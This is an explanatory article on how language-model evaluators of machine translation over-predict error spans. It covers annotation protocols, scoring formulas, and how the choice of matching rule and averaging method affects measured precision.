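# Over-prediction of errors by language-model evaluators of translation: false-positive error spans and precision

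## How people and language models mark translation errors

Machine translation evaluation means judging how well an automatic system has translated a text. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of this work. They show a model a sentence and its translation, and ask it to list the stretches of the translation that contain errors and grade the severity of each. They then test the model by comparing its list with the errors that human annotators marked in the same translation. Some models over-predict errors, flagging words that no annotator flagged, or a whole clause where a single word is wrong. This lowers a model's precision, the share of its marks that match the human annotation. Researchers can disagree about how bad low precision is, because annotators also miss errors and the figure depends on the rule for counting matches.

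### Why marked errors replaced single scores

A system that judges translations automatically is called a metric or an evaluator. Some evaluators need a reference, which is a professional translation of the same text. References rarely exist outside test sets. A company that has just run a manual through a translation system, for example, has only the source and the output. Judging a translation from those two alone is called quality estimation (QE). *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) describes it as estimating quality at run time. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, supplies most of the human annotations that researchers use in this area. It ran separate contests for quality estimation and for metrics until 2025. In the merged contest that WMT (2026) describes, the reference is optional.

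Early metrics such as BLEU counted the word sequences that a translation shared with a reference translation. Later ones such as COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict the score a human would give. Both kinds produce a single number, which people can use to compare two systems over a thousand sentences but not to find which word in a translation to fix.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argued in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that anyone who scores a translation has already identified its errors, at least implicitly, and may as well write them down and derive the score from them. They had professional translators mark errors in ten English-to-German translations from the 2020 WMT competition, three of them by humans. WMT's own raters, who gave scores from 0 to 100, had ranked one of the human translations last, but the professionals' error marks put the human translations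 in the top three places. The difference was partly due to the annotators rather than the method, because professionals who only gave scores from 0 to 6 also ranked the human translations highest, though less clearly.

Language models also had trouble scoring translations directly. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) asked PaLM and PaLM-2, Google's models at the time, for a score from 0 to 100 and almost always got one of a few values, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95. When they had PaLM-2 list errors and computed the score from the list, the scores were spread out much more like human scores.

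### What an annotator does

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018 as a general catalogue of translation faults. WMT uses the version that Freitag and colleagues adapted from it. The annotator, a professional translator, reads source and translation side by side, one segment at a time (a segment is a sentence or a short paragraph), with the rest of the document in view. On finding an error, the annotator does three things:

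1. highlights the words concerned, which makes them an error span;
2. picks a category, such as accuracy/mistranslation, accuracy/omission, fluency/grammar or style/awkward;
3. picks a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but misleads nobody. A neutral mark records a personal preference and costs nothing.

The instructions also govern how much to mark. Annotators should be as fine-grained as possible, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. If several errors occur in the same stretch of text, only the most severe counts. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. If the text is too garbled to mark individual errors, they apply a single "non-translation" mark to the whole segment. A model that doesn't follow these conventions will disagree with the annotators even where it identifies the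 errors correctly. For example, if it marks six genuine errors in a segment, at least one will have no matching human mark.

MQM is slow and requires trained annotators. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler protocol, ESA, in which annotators mark error spans as minor or major but don't categorize them. If the translation omits content, the annotator marks the word MISSING, which appears at the end of the text. The annotator then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with written descriptions at four points. A score of 66, for example, means that the translation preserves most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes. Annotators can see their marks while scoring, but the score isn't calculated from them. In their experiment, the typical annotator needed 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM.

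The tutorial that these annotators had to pass illustrates the scale. The German source means "The dog ran outside". For "The dog walked outside", the annotator marks "walked" as a minor error and sets the slider to 80. For "The dog stayed inside", the last two words are a major error and the score drops to 20. On another screen, the translation is correct but "ran" is already marked as an error, and the annotator has to remove the mark, which gives practice in correcting false positives.

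The ESA guidelines let annotators highlight "the word or rough area where the error appears", so annotators do not have to mark exactly where an error begins and ends. When a model's span is a word longer than the human one, the difference may come from the annotator's rough marking.

In the 2025 error-span contest, the organisers used MQM annotations for two of the fifteen language pairs and ESA annotations for the other thirteen (WMT, 2025). For 2026 they moved to a successor protocol, which *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, on the theory that spotting a mistake in one helps them find it in the next. With three translations on the screen, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and two annotators' scores for the same translation were closer together. Under any protocol,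 researchers call the human marks against which they test an evaluator "gold annotation". The term slightly overstates the marks' reliability, since annotators differ in how thorough they are.

### From marks to a score

MQM annotators only mark errors, and researchers compute a score from the marks. Freitag and colleagues set the usual weights of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and found that 5 gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. A minor punctuation error counts for 0.1 points and a non-translation for 25. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes have, because they expected annotators to disagree about which errors were major and which were critical.

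Evaluators built on language models mostly bring it back. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, give the formula in this form:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − 1 × minor)

Here "critical", "major" and "minor" stand for the number of errors of each severity in the segment. One major and two minor errors give a score of −7. A single critical error or five major ones lower the score to −25, the minimum. Lu and colleagues explain this minimum as a guard against evaluators that find too many errors.

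The formula does not include span length. A model that marks six words where one is wrong gets the same score as a model that marks only the wrong word. Each additional span lowers the score by at least one point until the score reaches its floor.

Different projects score translations on different scales. Zerva and colleagues count a critical error as 10 instead of 25, subtract the penalties from 100 and divide by the number of words. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) subtracts 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor error, which nearly keeps the old ratio between the two.

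### Trained evaluators and prompted evaluators

An evaluator can learn to mark error spans from annotated examples, usually as a tagger, a network that labels every word of the translation. The best-known tagger is *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), which reads the translation together with the source, a reference or both. It labels each subword (a word or a piece of one) as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. It then merges adjacent subwords labelled as errors into one span, which takes the worst severity among them. Two separate errors in neighbouring words therefore become one span, whereas an MQM annotator would have recorded two. The same network also predicts an overall score. Guerreiro and colleagues trained it first on about a million translations with human scores, then on 176,000 with marked errors.

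A newer kind of trained evaluator writes its answer as text. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Google's paper on its entries to the 2025 contest, describes a version of the open model Gemma 3 fine-tuned to generate error spans with their severities and categories.

The alternative is to prompt a general language model to do the task without training it further. Later prompts follow two from 2023. In one of these, AutoMQM, Fernandes and colleagues instruct the model to identify the major and minor errors in a translation, and add a few annotated examples from the same language pair. Without examples, the answers were uninformative or hard to parse; quality rose with up to four examples and then levelled off. The model returns a line of entries of the form *span - severity/category*. The prompt's definition of a minor error includes "purely subjective opinions about the translation", which the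 MQM guidelines treat as neutral and do not penalize. The larger PaLM-2 model marked spans of about five words on average, compared with two in the gold annotation.

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, wanted a prompt that works for any language pair, so they used the same three examples for all of them: English to German, English to Czech and Chinese to English. They instruct GPT-4 to act as an annotator of translation quality and give it the source, the translation, a list of categories (including "no-error") and three severities. Critical errors inhibit comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable, and minor errors do neither. These definitions depend on how easily the text reads, whereas an MQM annotator marks an error as major if it may mislead the reader, which even a fluent mistranslation can do.

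To see what comes back, take the German sentence *Der alte Hund schläft heute im Garten* ("The old dog is sleeping in the garden today") and this faulty translation:

> The old cat is sleeping in the kitchen today.

An invented answer in the GEMBA-MQM format would look like this:

> Critical: no-error
> Major: accuracy/mistranslation - "cat"; accuracy/mistranslation - "in the kitchen"
> Minor: style/awkward - "is sleeping"

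A program then finds the position of the quoted words in the translation and counts the entries under each heading to compute the score. Omissions are awkward in this format because the missing words have no position in the translation. In one of the three fixed examples, the model is supposed to quote "the account holder" from the English source because the phrase is missing from the German text.

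Each of the three fixed examples contains three or four errors, so the prompt never shows the model what to return for a clean translation, although the "no-error" category allows for one. Later users of the prompt have added warnings. In the variant in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), the model must return a machine-readable list with an explanation for each span and include "no spans that do not contain errors".

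Both families are still in use. WMT planned to run xCOMET and the general models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra as baselines for its 2026 contest. Entrants give each span's start and end positions in the translation, label its severity minor or major, and report omissions in a separate field.

### True positives, false positives, precision and recall

Suppose a human annotator has marked two major errors in the sentence about the cat: "cat", which should be "dog", and "kitchen", which should be "garden". The model has marked three spans. Comparing the two sets of spans requires a rule for when a model's span matches a human's. Under the strictest rule, exact match, both spans must start and end at the same characters.

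| Model's span | Human span | Result under exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "cat" | "cat" | true positive |
| "is sleeping" | none | false positive |
| "in the kitchen" | "kitchen" | false positive; the human span "kitchen" becomes a false negative |

A true positive is a model's span that matches a gold span, and a false positive is one that matches none. A false negative is a gold span that no model span matches. All three terms are relative to the gold annotation. For example, "is sleeping" is a false positive because the annotator did not mark it, even if a second annotator would have.

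Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, define the two ratios in the standard way:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The denominator of precision is everything the model marked, and the denominator of recall is everything the human marked. In the example, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. Researchers often combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.4 here. If the model marks nothing, precision would be zero divided by zero, so Perrella and colleagues set it to 1. They also set recall to 1 when the human marks nothing.

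The scoring formula gives −10 for the human's marks and −11 for the model's, so the model's extra marking lowers the translation's score by only one point. Precision falls far more, and much of that drop comes from the choice of matching rule. If any overlap between two spans counts as a match, "in the kitchen" matches "kitchen", precision doubles to 2/3, and recall rises to 1.

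## Too many spans and spans that are too long

In the sentence about the cat, the model's span "is sleeping" is surplus because it overlaps nothing the annotator marked. Its span "in the kitchen" is overlong because it covers the correct words "in the" as well as the real error, "kitchen". Both are forms of over-prediction, in which the evaluator marks more text as erroneous than the gold annotation does.

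A model can mark more spans than an annotator, more words, or both. If an annotator marks three single words in a ten-word clause and the model marks the whole clause, the model has marked fewer spans but more than three times as many words.

Low precision doesn't always mean over-prediction. An evaluator that marks as many words as the annotator, but different ones, has a precision of zero without over-predicting at all. When precision and recall count the same units against the same gold annotation, they share a numerator, so dividing one by the other shows how much the evaluator marks:

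recall / precision = amount the evaluator marked / amount the annotator marked

In the cat sentence, exact match gave a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. Recall divided by precision is 1.5, which is the ratio of the three predicted spans to the two in the reference annotation. A ratio above 1 indicates over-prediction.

### Four faults with different effects

Evaluators can also mark one error more than once. If an annotator marks "in the kitchen" as a single error and a model returns "in the" and "kitchen" separately, both pieces overlap the gold span. But Perrella and colleagues match each gold span with only one predicted span, so one of the pieces still counts as a false positive. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in dialectal Arabic translation, reports that merging such fragments improved its results under two scoring rules.

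A model can also label a real minor error "major", which makes the penalty too large but doesn't mark any extra text as an error.

The table shows what each fault adds, using the weights of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

| Fault | Example | Extra words | Extra spans | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus span | "is sleeping", marked as minor | 2 | 1 | −1 |
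| Overlong span | "in the kitchen" instead of "kitchen" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One error marked twice | "kitchen" as a major mistranslation and again as a minor style error | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Inflated severity | a minor error marked as major | 0 | 0 | −4 |

No single column shows all four faults. Scores alone don't show overlong spans, and counts of marked words don't show duplicates or wrong severities. Some WMT contests halve the credit for a match with the wrong severity, but as Perrella and colleagues point out, that rule still treats spurious minor and major errors as equally serious.

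### Where an error begins and ends

These definitions depend on errors having a definite extent, which they often lack. If the source says that the committee accepted the proposal and the translation says "The committee rejected the proposal", a model might mark all five words because the whole statement is false. Under MQM's instruction to be fine-grained, that span is too long, and only "rejected" should be marked, because replacing that word repairs the sentence.

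The test works less well when a sentence can be repaired in more than one way. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt asked professional translators to mark the shortest span that contained each problem. One Spanish sentence had "había sido" ("had been") where it needed "había ido" ("had gone"). One annotator marked "sido" and another marked "había sido". A model that marks both words has produced an overlong span if the first annotation is used as gold, but an exact match if the second is. The same annotators agreed that the words "primer año estudiante de PPE" (a first-year student of PPE) were in the wrong order, but not on whether "de PPE" was part of the error. There are two correct orders, and only one requires moving those words.

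*Agree to Disagree* (Popović, 2021) measured how closely annotators agreed on which words to mark. Fifteen annotators highlighted problems in machine translations of English user reviews into Croatian and Serbian. For each kind of problem, Popović computed the overlap between two annotators as twice the number of words both had marked, divided by the sum of the words each had marked, which equals the F-score of one annotator against the other. When the annotators were looking for changes in meaning, the overlap was about 84% for mistranslated and untranslated words, but only 63% for negation and 60% for word order, where the problem can extend over most of a sentence.

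Human annotators also mark spans that are too long. Popović found that annotators sometimes marked a run of consecutive words when only a few of them were wrong, and called this "error propagation". Error propagation and marks that reflected personal taste together accounted for about a quarter of the words marked for changed meaning. The share was 38% when annotators judged comprehensibility without seeing the source. These annotators were not told to keep their spans short, so professional MQM annotations may contain less error propagation.

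Sometimes one error causes another. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, give a Croatian translation of "websites provide" in which the verb is correctly plural but the noun is wrongly singular, so the two don't agree. Under the MQM guidelines, the annotator marks only the noun, since making it plural would also fix the agreement. If a model marks both words, its span for the verb counts as a false positive, even though the disagreement is real.

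An evaluator can find the right problem but mark the wrong place. One of Popović's sentences contained the name of the board game "Last Night on Earth" followed by its abbreviation, LNOE. The machine translated the name but not the abbreviation. One annotator marked the translated name and the other marked the untranslated abbreviation. Both were marking the same inconsistency, but their spans do not overlap, so scoring either annotation against the other would give one surplus span and one missed error.

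Omissions leave no text in the translation to mark. MQM annotators may highlight the missing words in the source, while ESA annotators use a placeholder at the end of the translation. Klubička and colleagues counted one "phantom token" for every omission, so that a system could not lower its error rate by leaving words out. Without a clear convention, annotators mark omissions differently. One of Popović's annotators highlighted the correct words on either side of a gap, while another inserted two omission marks. Omissions had the lowest overlap of any identified problem, at 35%. A language model that quotes the words next to a gap may have found a real omission, but if the annotator marked it in the source, the quoted words count as a false positive.

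A phrase can also be correct but awkward, as in "The old dog does its sleeping in the garden today". Whether a mark on "does its sleeping" is a false positive depends on the protocol. Kocmi and colleagues' ESA guidelines define a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that "could be better/more natural", so an annotator should mark it. An MQM annotator can mark it as a minor style error or treat it as a matter of taste, which carries no penalty. Popović's annotators would have had no reason to mark it when they were checking for changed meaning.

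### The AutoMQM experiment

Fernandes and colleagues named the problem in 2023, when they compared AutoMQM's spans with human annotations. They ran two sizes of PaLM-2, Bison and the larger Unicorn, each with and without a reference translation. The test data from WMT's 2022 metrics contest included 1,315 English–German segments translated by 13 systems and 1,875 Chinese–English segments translated by 14.

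The examples in the prompt came from the previous year's annotations. A program discarded any set of examples that had fewer than three errors, only one error category, or numbers of major and minor errors that differed by more than two. Fernandes and colleagues tried 100 sets for each number of examples and compared them by how well the resulting scores correlated with human scores, not by how precise the spans were. They used the best sets for their main score results.

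For comparison, they ran COMET-WL, a smaller network trained to label every word of a translation OK or BAD. They joined consecutive BAD words into spans and treated every span as a major error.

To compare spans, they reduced each annotation to the set of word positions it covers. Let M be the positions that the evaluator marked, G the positions inside gold spans, and G-major the positions inside major gold spans. Then:

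span precision = number of positions in both M and G / number of positions in M

major recall = number of positions in both M and G-major / number of positions in G-major

In the cat sentence, the evaluator marked "cat is sleeping in the kitchen", positions 3 to 8. The gold errors are at positions 3 and 8, and both are major. Span precision is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and major recall is 1. Of the four wrongly marked words, two come from the extra span and two from the span that is too long.

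Because M is a set, marking a word twice or splitting an error into adjacent pieces has no effect. Severity matters only in major recall, and only for the gold spans. Long spans count for more than short ones, so one surplus span of ten words lowers span precision as much as five surplus spans of two words. Perrella and colleagues consider this a defect of such measures, since MQM treats every span as one error whatever its length. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of annotated translations into Chinese languages, applies the measure to a newer set of models.

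Fernandes and colleagues computed precision over errors of every severity, because they wanted every predicted error to be one that annotators had also marked, but they restricted recall to major errors, which affect quality most. They also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for words marked at random.

| Evaluator | Reference | En–De precision | En–De major recall | En–De MCC | Zh–En precision | Zh–En major recall | Zh–En MCC |
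| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET-WL | no | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.364 | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| Bison | yes | 0.095 | 0.749 | 0.060 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.109 |
| Unicorn | yes | 0.175 | 0.628 | 0.193 | 0.238 | 0.476 | 0.143 |
| Bison | no | 0.119 | 0.520 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.311 | 0.091 |
| Unicorn | no | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.150 | 0.229 | 0.488 | 0.133 |

The trained tagger was the most precise evaluator in both language pairs, but Unicorn found at least twice as many of the words in major errors. The two had similar correlation coefficients. The paper's introduction says the PaLM-2 models identified over half of the words in major errors, which is true for English–German but not for Chinese–English, where the highest recall was 0.488.

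Bison with a reference is the extreme case. It marked three quarters of the words in major English–German errors, but more than nine in ten of the words it marked were outside any gold span. Its coefficient of 0.060 is not far above that of random marking, so much of that recall must come from how much text it marked.

Dividing recall by precision roughly estimates how many words an evaluator marked relative to the annotators. This requires recall over all errors, so the calculation assumes that the evaluators found minor errors as often as major ones. They probably found a smaller share of the minor errors, which would make the estimates too high. On that assumption, Bison with a reference marked almost eight times as many English–German words as the annotators did, and Unicorn with a reference marked 3.6 times as many. COMET-WL marked slightly fewer than the annotators. In Chinese–English,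 Bison with a reference marked about as many words as the annotators, but they had not marked three quarters of the words it chose, so its low precision there comes from misplaced spans rather than over-prediction.

### Scores hid the extra marking

Fernandes and colleagues also turned the marked errors into scores and compared these with the human scores. For whole systems, they counted how often the evaluator and the annotators agreed on which of two translation systems was better. For single segments, they reported the Pearson correlation and a pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment for which the evaluator and the annotators agreed that one was better or that the two were tied. Random scores would reach 33%.

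| Evaluator | Reference | System accuracy | En–De Pearson | En–De pairwise | Zh–En Pearson | Zh–En pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET-WL | no | 71.6% | 0.418 | 57.1% | 0.406 | 51.5% |
| Bison | yes | 84.0% | 0.369 | 59.2% | 0.355 | 48.4% |
| Unicorn | yes | 87.6% | 0.432 | 59.1% | 0.442 | 51.8% |
| Bison | no | 87.6% | 0.297 | 55.2% | 0.331 | 48.0% |
| Unicorn | no | 83.4% | 0.368 | 56.4% | 0.429 | 50.2% |

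Listing errors helped Unicorn. When it scored translations directly, its system accuracy was 86.4% with a reference and 80.5% without one. The results for Bison were mixed. MetricX-XXL, a metric trained on human scores, remained well ahead on single segments, with Pearson correlations of 0.549 and 0.581.

The second table is little help in choosing an evaluator to show editors where the errors are, because its figures barely reflect how precisely an evaluator marks them. Bison with a reference had the lowest span precision in English–German and the highest pairwise accuracy of the five. COMET-WL had the highest span precision and the lowest system accuracy, although treating every span as major must have made its scores cruder.

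### How much precision was lost to length

Unicorn's spans average about five words and the gold spans about two, which makes it possible to estimate how much precision was lost to overlong spans and how much to surplus ones. The human average of two words looks plausible. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) reports average lengths of 11.3 for English–German and 13.5 for Chinese–English in a sample of MQM data. These lengths are presumably in characters, which would also be about two words.

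Suppose every one of Unicorn's five-word spans had contained one complete two-word error. Two in five marked words would have been right, for a span precision of 0.4. Unicorn's actual precision was between 0.150 and 0.238, so length alone cannot explain the loss. If surplus spans explain the rest, then

span precision = 0.4 × share of spans that contain an error

For English–German with a reference, that share is 0.175 / 0.4, or 44%, and the other 56% of the spans are surplus. The last three columns of the table divide up every 100 words that Unicorn marked.

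| Unicorn | Spans that contain an error | Words in gold errors | Correct words around an error | Words in surplus spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En–De, with reference | 44% | 18 | 26 | 56 |
| En–De, without | 38% | 15 | 22 | 63 |
| Zh–En, with reference | 60% | 24 | 36 | 40 |
| Zh–En, without | 57% | 23 | 34 | 43 |

In English–German, surplus spans and overlong spans lowered precision by about the same amount. With a reference, deleting every surplus span would have raised precision from 0.175 to 0.40. Keeping the surplus spans but cutting every span to two words, without losing any gold words, would have raised it to 0.44. In Chinese–English, span length lowered precision more than surplus spans did. Deleting the surplus spans would again have given 0.40, but shortening all spans would have given 0.60.

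When given a reference, Unicorn marked at most 3.6 times as many English–German words as the annotators did, in spans 2.5 times as long, which works out to roughly 1.4 spans for each human span. In Chinese–English it marked about twice as many words, which works out to only 0.8 spans for each human span. It therefore seems to have over-predicted in Chinese–English by marking too much text around each error rather than by reporting too many errors.

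These estimates depend on two rounded averages that Fernandes and colleagues report for Unicorn without saying which language pair they describe or whether the model had a reference. "About five" could be anything from 4.5 to 5.5, and "about two" anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The surplus share with a reference could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 69% for English–German and from 13% to 57% for Chinese–English.

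The estimate also assumes that each span that hits an error covers exactly one whole gold error. If some spans cover only part of an error, more spans must be hits and fewer are surplus. If long spans tend to match long errors, or cover two errors, the surplus share is higher than the table shows. The estimated number of surplus spans doesn't depend on their lengths, because the formula uses only the overall average, but the last two columns assume that surplus spans are as long as the others.

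These numbers are not a reliable guide to current models. PaLM-2 dates from 2023, and newer models can mark too few spans instead of too many. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt which imply that the model marked only about 0.6 spans for every span that professional linguists marked.

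## How the scoring rule rewards or punishes extra marking

Two researchers can score the same evaluator on the same translations and report precisions that differ by a factor of two or more, because the field has no settled rule for matching predicted spans to gold spans. The rules differ most in how they treat over-prediction. Under some, every extra word marked lowers the model's score, while under others a model can raise its score by marking more text. In March 2026, Perrella and colleagues compared the main rules and tested them by deliberately damaging annotations to see whether the scores fell.

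### Four rules and one sentence

Suppose a translation of the German sentence about the dog gets the animal right and the place wrong:

> The old dog is sleeping in the kitchen today.

The annotator marks "kitchen" (7 characters). The model marks "in the kitchen" (14 characters, counting spaces), which is too long, and "is sleeping" (11 characters), which the annotator did not mark.

**Exact match**, the strict rule from the earlier example, counts only identical spans:

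precision = identical pairs / predicted spans

recall = identical pairs / gold spans

Neither of the model's spans is identical to "kitchen", so precision and recall are both 0.

**Match with partial overlap** gives full credit to any pair of spans that share at least τ characters. Researchers usually set τ to 1.

precision = overlapping pairs / predicted spans

recall = overlapping pairs / gold spans

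"In the kitchen" overlaps the gold span and "is sleeping" doesn't. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1.

**Match with partial overlap and partial credit** (MPP) is the rule that Perrella and colleagues recommend. It also pairs spans that share at least one character, but the credit depends on how well they fit:

precision = sum over pairs of (shared characters / length of predicted span) / predicted spans

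recall = sum over pairs of (shared characters / length of gold span) / gold spans

Half of "in the kitchen" lies inside the gold span, so it scores 0.5. The surplus span scores 0, so precision, averaged over the two predicted spans, is 0.25. Recall is 1 because the prediction covers all of "kitchen".

**The WMT25 rule**, from the 2025 contest, doesn't pair spans at all. For each character of the translation, let m be the number of predicted spans that cover it and g the number of gold spans that cover it. Then, summing over all characters:

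precision = sum of min(m, g) / sum of m

recall = sum of min(m, g) / sum of g

The model marked 25 characters and 7 of them are in the gold span, so precision is 0.28 and recall is again 1.

The table gives the precision of this prediction and of four others for the same sentence.

| Predicted spans | Exact match | Partial overlap | MPP | WMT25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "kitchen" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
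| "in the kitchen" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "kitchen", "is sleeping" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| "in the kitchen", "is sleeping" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| the whole sentence as one span | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Partial-overlap scoring gives perfect precision and recall to a model that marks the whole sentence. Exact match is too strict, since it penalizes a span with two unnecessary words as much as a missed error.

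MPP and the WMT25 rule give similar precision here, but the WMT25 rule penalizes longer surplus spans more heavily, while MPP ignores their length. If the model had marked the shorter span "old" instead of "is sleeping", precision would have risen from 0.28 to 0.41 under the WMT25 rule and stayed at 0.25 under MPP. MPP is closer to how MQM counts errors, whereas the WMT25 rule's character count is closer to what an editor sees on the screen, which is how much of the highlighted text is wrong.

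The choice of rule also affects the ratio of recall to precision, a measure of over-marking. For the model's prediction, the ratio is 2 under partial overlap, because the model marked two spans and the annotator marked one. It is 3.6 under the WMT25 rule, because the model marked 25 characters and the annotator marked 7. It is 4 under MPP, because the model marked twice as many spans as the annotator and its matching span was twice as long as the error. An MPP ratio alone therefore doesn't distinguish marking too many spans from marking spans that are too long.

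None of these formulas includes severity, but WMT named a severity-weighted F-score as the main measure of its 2025 contest. That score gives half credit when a match has the wrong severity. Under this rule, if the model had called "kitchen" a minor error and the annotator had called it major, precision would have been 0.14 instead of 0.28.

### One span that covers two errors

The rules also differ when one predicted span overlaps several gold spans. In the earlier translation, which also had "cat" for "dog", a model might mark "cat is sleeping in the kitchen" as a single error. That span has 30 characters, 10 of which belong to the two gold errors. The WMT25 rule gives a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1. MPP matches each span with at most one other and chooses the matching with the highest F-score, which here pairs the predicted span with "kitchen". Precision is then 0.23 and recall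 0.5, since "cat" is unmatched.

The WMT25 rule does not penalize the opposite fault, splitting one error into many spans. Perrella and colleagues point out that a model could mark every letter of every error as a separate span and still get a perfect F-score. If the errors were "cat" and "kitchen", the model would mark ten errors instead of two. If all ten were major, the MQM score would be −25 instead of −10. Under MPP, precision would be only 0.2.

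WMT has changed its scoring rule several times. In 2019 and 2020 the rule gave partial credit much as MPP does, but let one long prediction count as finding several errors. In 2023 and 2024 it counted characters and ignored how many spans covered each one, so marking "kitchen" twice carried no penalty. Under the 2025 version the duplicate halves precision. Precision figures from different years of the contest would therefore not be comparable even if the languages and translations had stayed the same.

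Perrella and colleagues chose one-to-one pairing because MQM scores depend on the number of errors. They accept that a researcher who only cares about where the errors are might choose otherwise.

### Longer spans, higher scores

Nobody knows the true ranking of evaluators, so the scoring rules can't be checked against it. Perrella and colleagues instead constructed evaluators that ought to do worse. They took the spans that four prompted models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235b and gpt-oss 120b) had marked in WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2024 and added more and more characters to both ends of each span. The lengthened spans mark the same places less precisely, so a sound rule should give them lower scores.

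Scores fell under MPP as the spans grew. They dropped almost to zero under exact match after a few added characters, and Perrella and colleagues consider exact match too strict for a task where people disagree about boundaries. Scores rose under partial overlap, because a longer span is more likely to touch some gold span and the rule doesn't penalize the extra text.

This test used τ = 1, the most lenient threshold. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because a longer span that includes "kitchen" still overlaps all seven of its characters. Setting τ above 3 would also prevent any model from getting credit for finding "cat".

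Character-level scoring penalises extra marking, but sometimes too little to discourage it. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* describes a contest on Arabic dialects in which half of the overall score was a character-overlap F-score and the other half depended on the error category. On the 138 development examples, marking the entire translation as one error of the most common category scored 0.3687, while the organisers' baseline model scored 0.2612. Under exact matching, the F-score for marking the entire translation was only 0.0474.

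The winning system was designed to take advantage of the character count. GPT-5.5 proposed the errors, usually marking only the word it judged wrong, and a small tagger then widened the spans. In cross-validation, widening raised the contest score by 0.0090 but the MPP score by only 0.0019. On the development set, it raised the contest score by 0.0059 and lowered the MPP score by 0.0014. Widening could also lower a sentence's score under the contest's rule. In one Egyptian sentence, GPT-5.5 had marked exactly the right word, and adding six characters cut the character F-score from 1 to 0.571.

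Part of the incentive comes from the F-score itself. With character counts it can be written as

F = 2 × shared characters / (marked characters + gold characters)

Suppose a model marks some additional text and a fraction q of it lies inside gold spans. For each added character, the numerator of F grows by 2q on average and the denominator grows by 1, so F rises whenever q is greater than F/2. GPT-5.5's unwidened spans had a character F-score of 0.51 on the contest's test set, so marking more text would raise the score if more than about 25.5% of that text lay inside gold spans.

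The same calculation works for whole spans under exact match and partial overlap. A model with an F-score of 0.2 can raise that score by adding spans even if only one in nine matches a gold error. The lower an evaluator's F-score, the more false positives it can add for each correct span without lowering the score. Tuning a prompt for the best F-score may therefore produce a model that over-predicts, even under a rule that measures length properly.

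### Averaging over segments without errors

For a whole test set, researchers either pool the spans of all segments and compute precision and recall once (micro-averaging), or compute them for each segment and average the results (macro-averaging). This choice can determine whether extra marking raises or lowers the score.

Annotators marked no errors in many of the translations. In the MQM test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, the share of translations with no marked errors ranged from 18.9% (Chinese–English, 2023) to 77.4% (English–Spanish, 2024). In the 2025 ESA data, it ranged from 45% to 75%, depending on the language pair.

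A segment's F-score is 1 if neither the annotator nor the model marks an error, and 0 if only the model marks one. An evaluator that never marks an error would therefore get a macro-averaged F-score of 0.774 on the English–Spanish data under any of the four matching rules, but a micro-averaged F-score of 0.

Perrella and colleagues tested this by deleting some of the models' spans at random. Random deletion can't make a model better at finding errors, yet the macro-averaged F-scores rose as they deleted more, while the micro-averaged scores fell. They then removed the span from every segment in which a model had marked only one. This increased the number of segments with no marks, and the macro-averaged scores rose further.

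Macro-averaging penalizes only the first false positive in a clean segment, which reduces that segment's score to zero. A model that marks one surplus span in each of six clean segments therefore loses six times as much as a model that marks all six in the same segment. With micro-averaging, the two models lose the same amount, at least when each span counts equally.

Recognising an error-free translation is useful because someone can publish it without further checking. WMT made this a separate contest for 2026. Evaluators label each segment as error-free or not, and the organisers score the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Labelling every segment error-free earns no credit, because a constant answer doesn't correlate with anything.

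### All wrong answers score zero

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, describe a related defect in the character-based F-score that WMT used in 2023. If the predicted and gold spans share no characters, the score is 0 however much the model marked. On a clean translation, wrongly marking one character as a minor error scores the same as wrongly marking a long span as a major error. The same is true of a faulty translation if the model marks only correct text.

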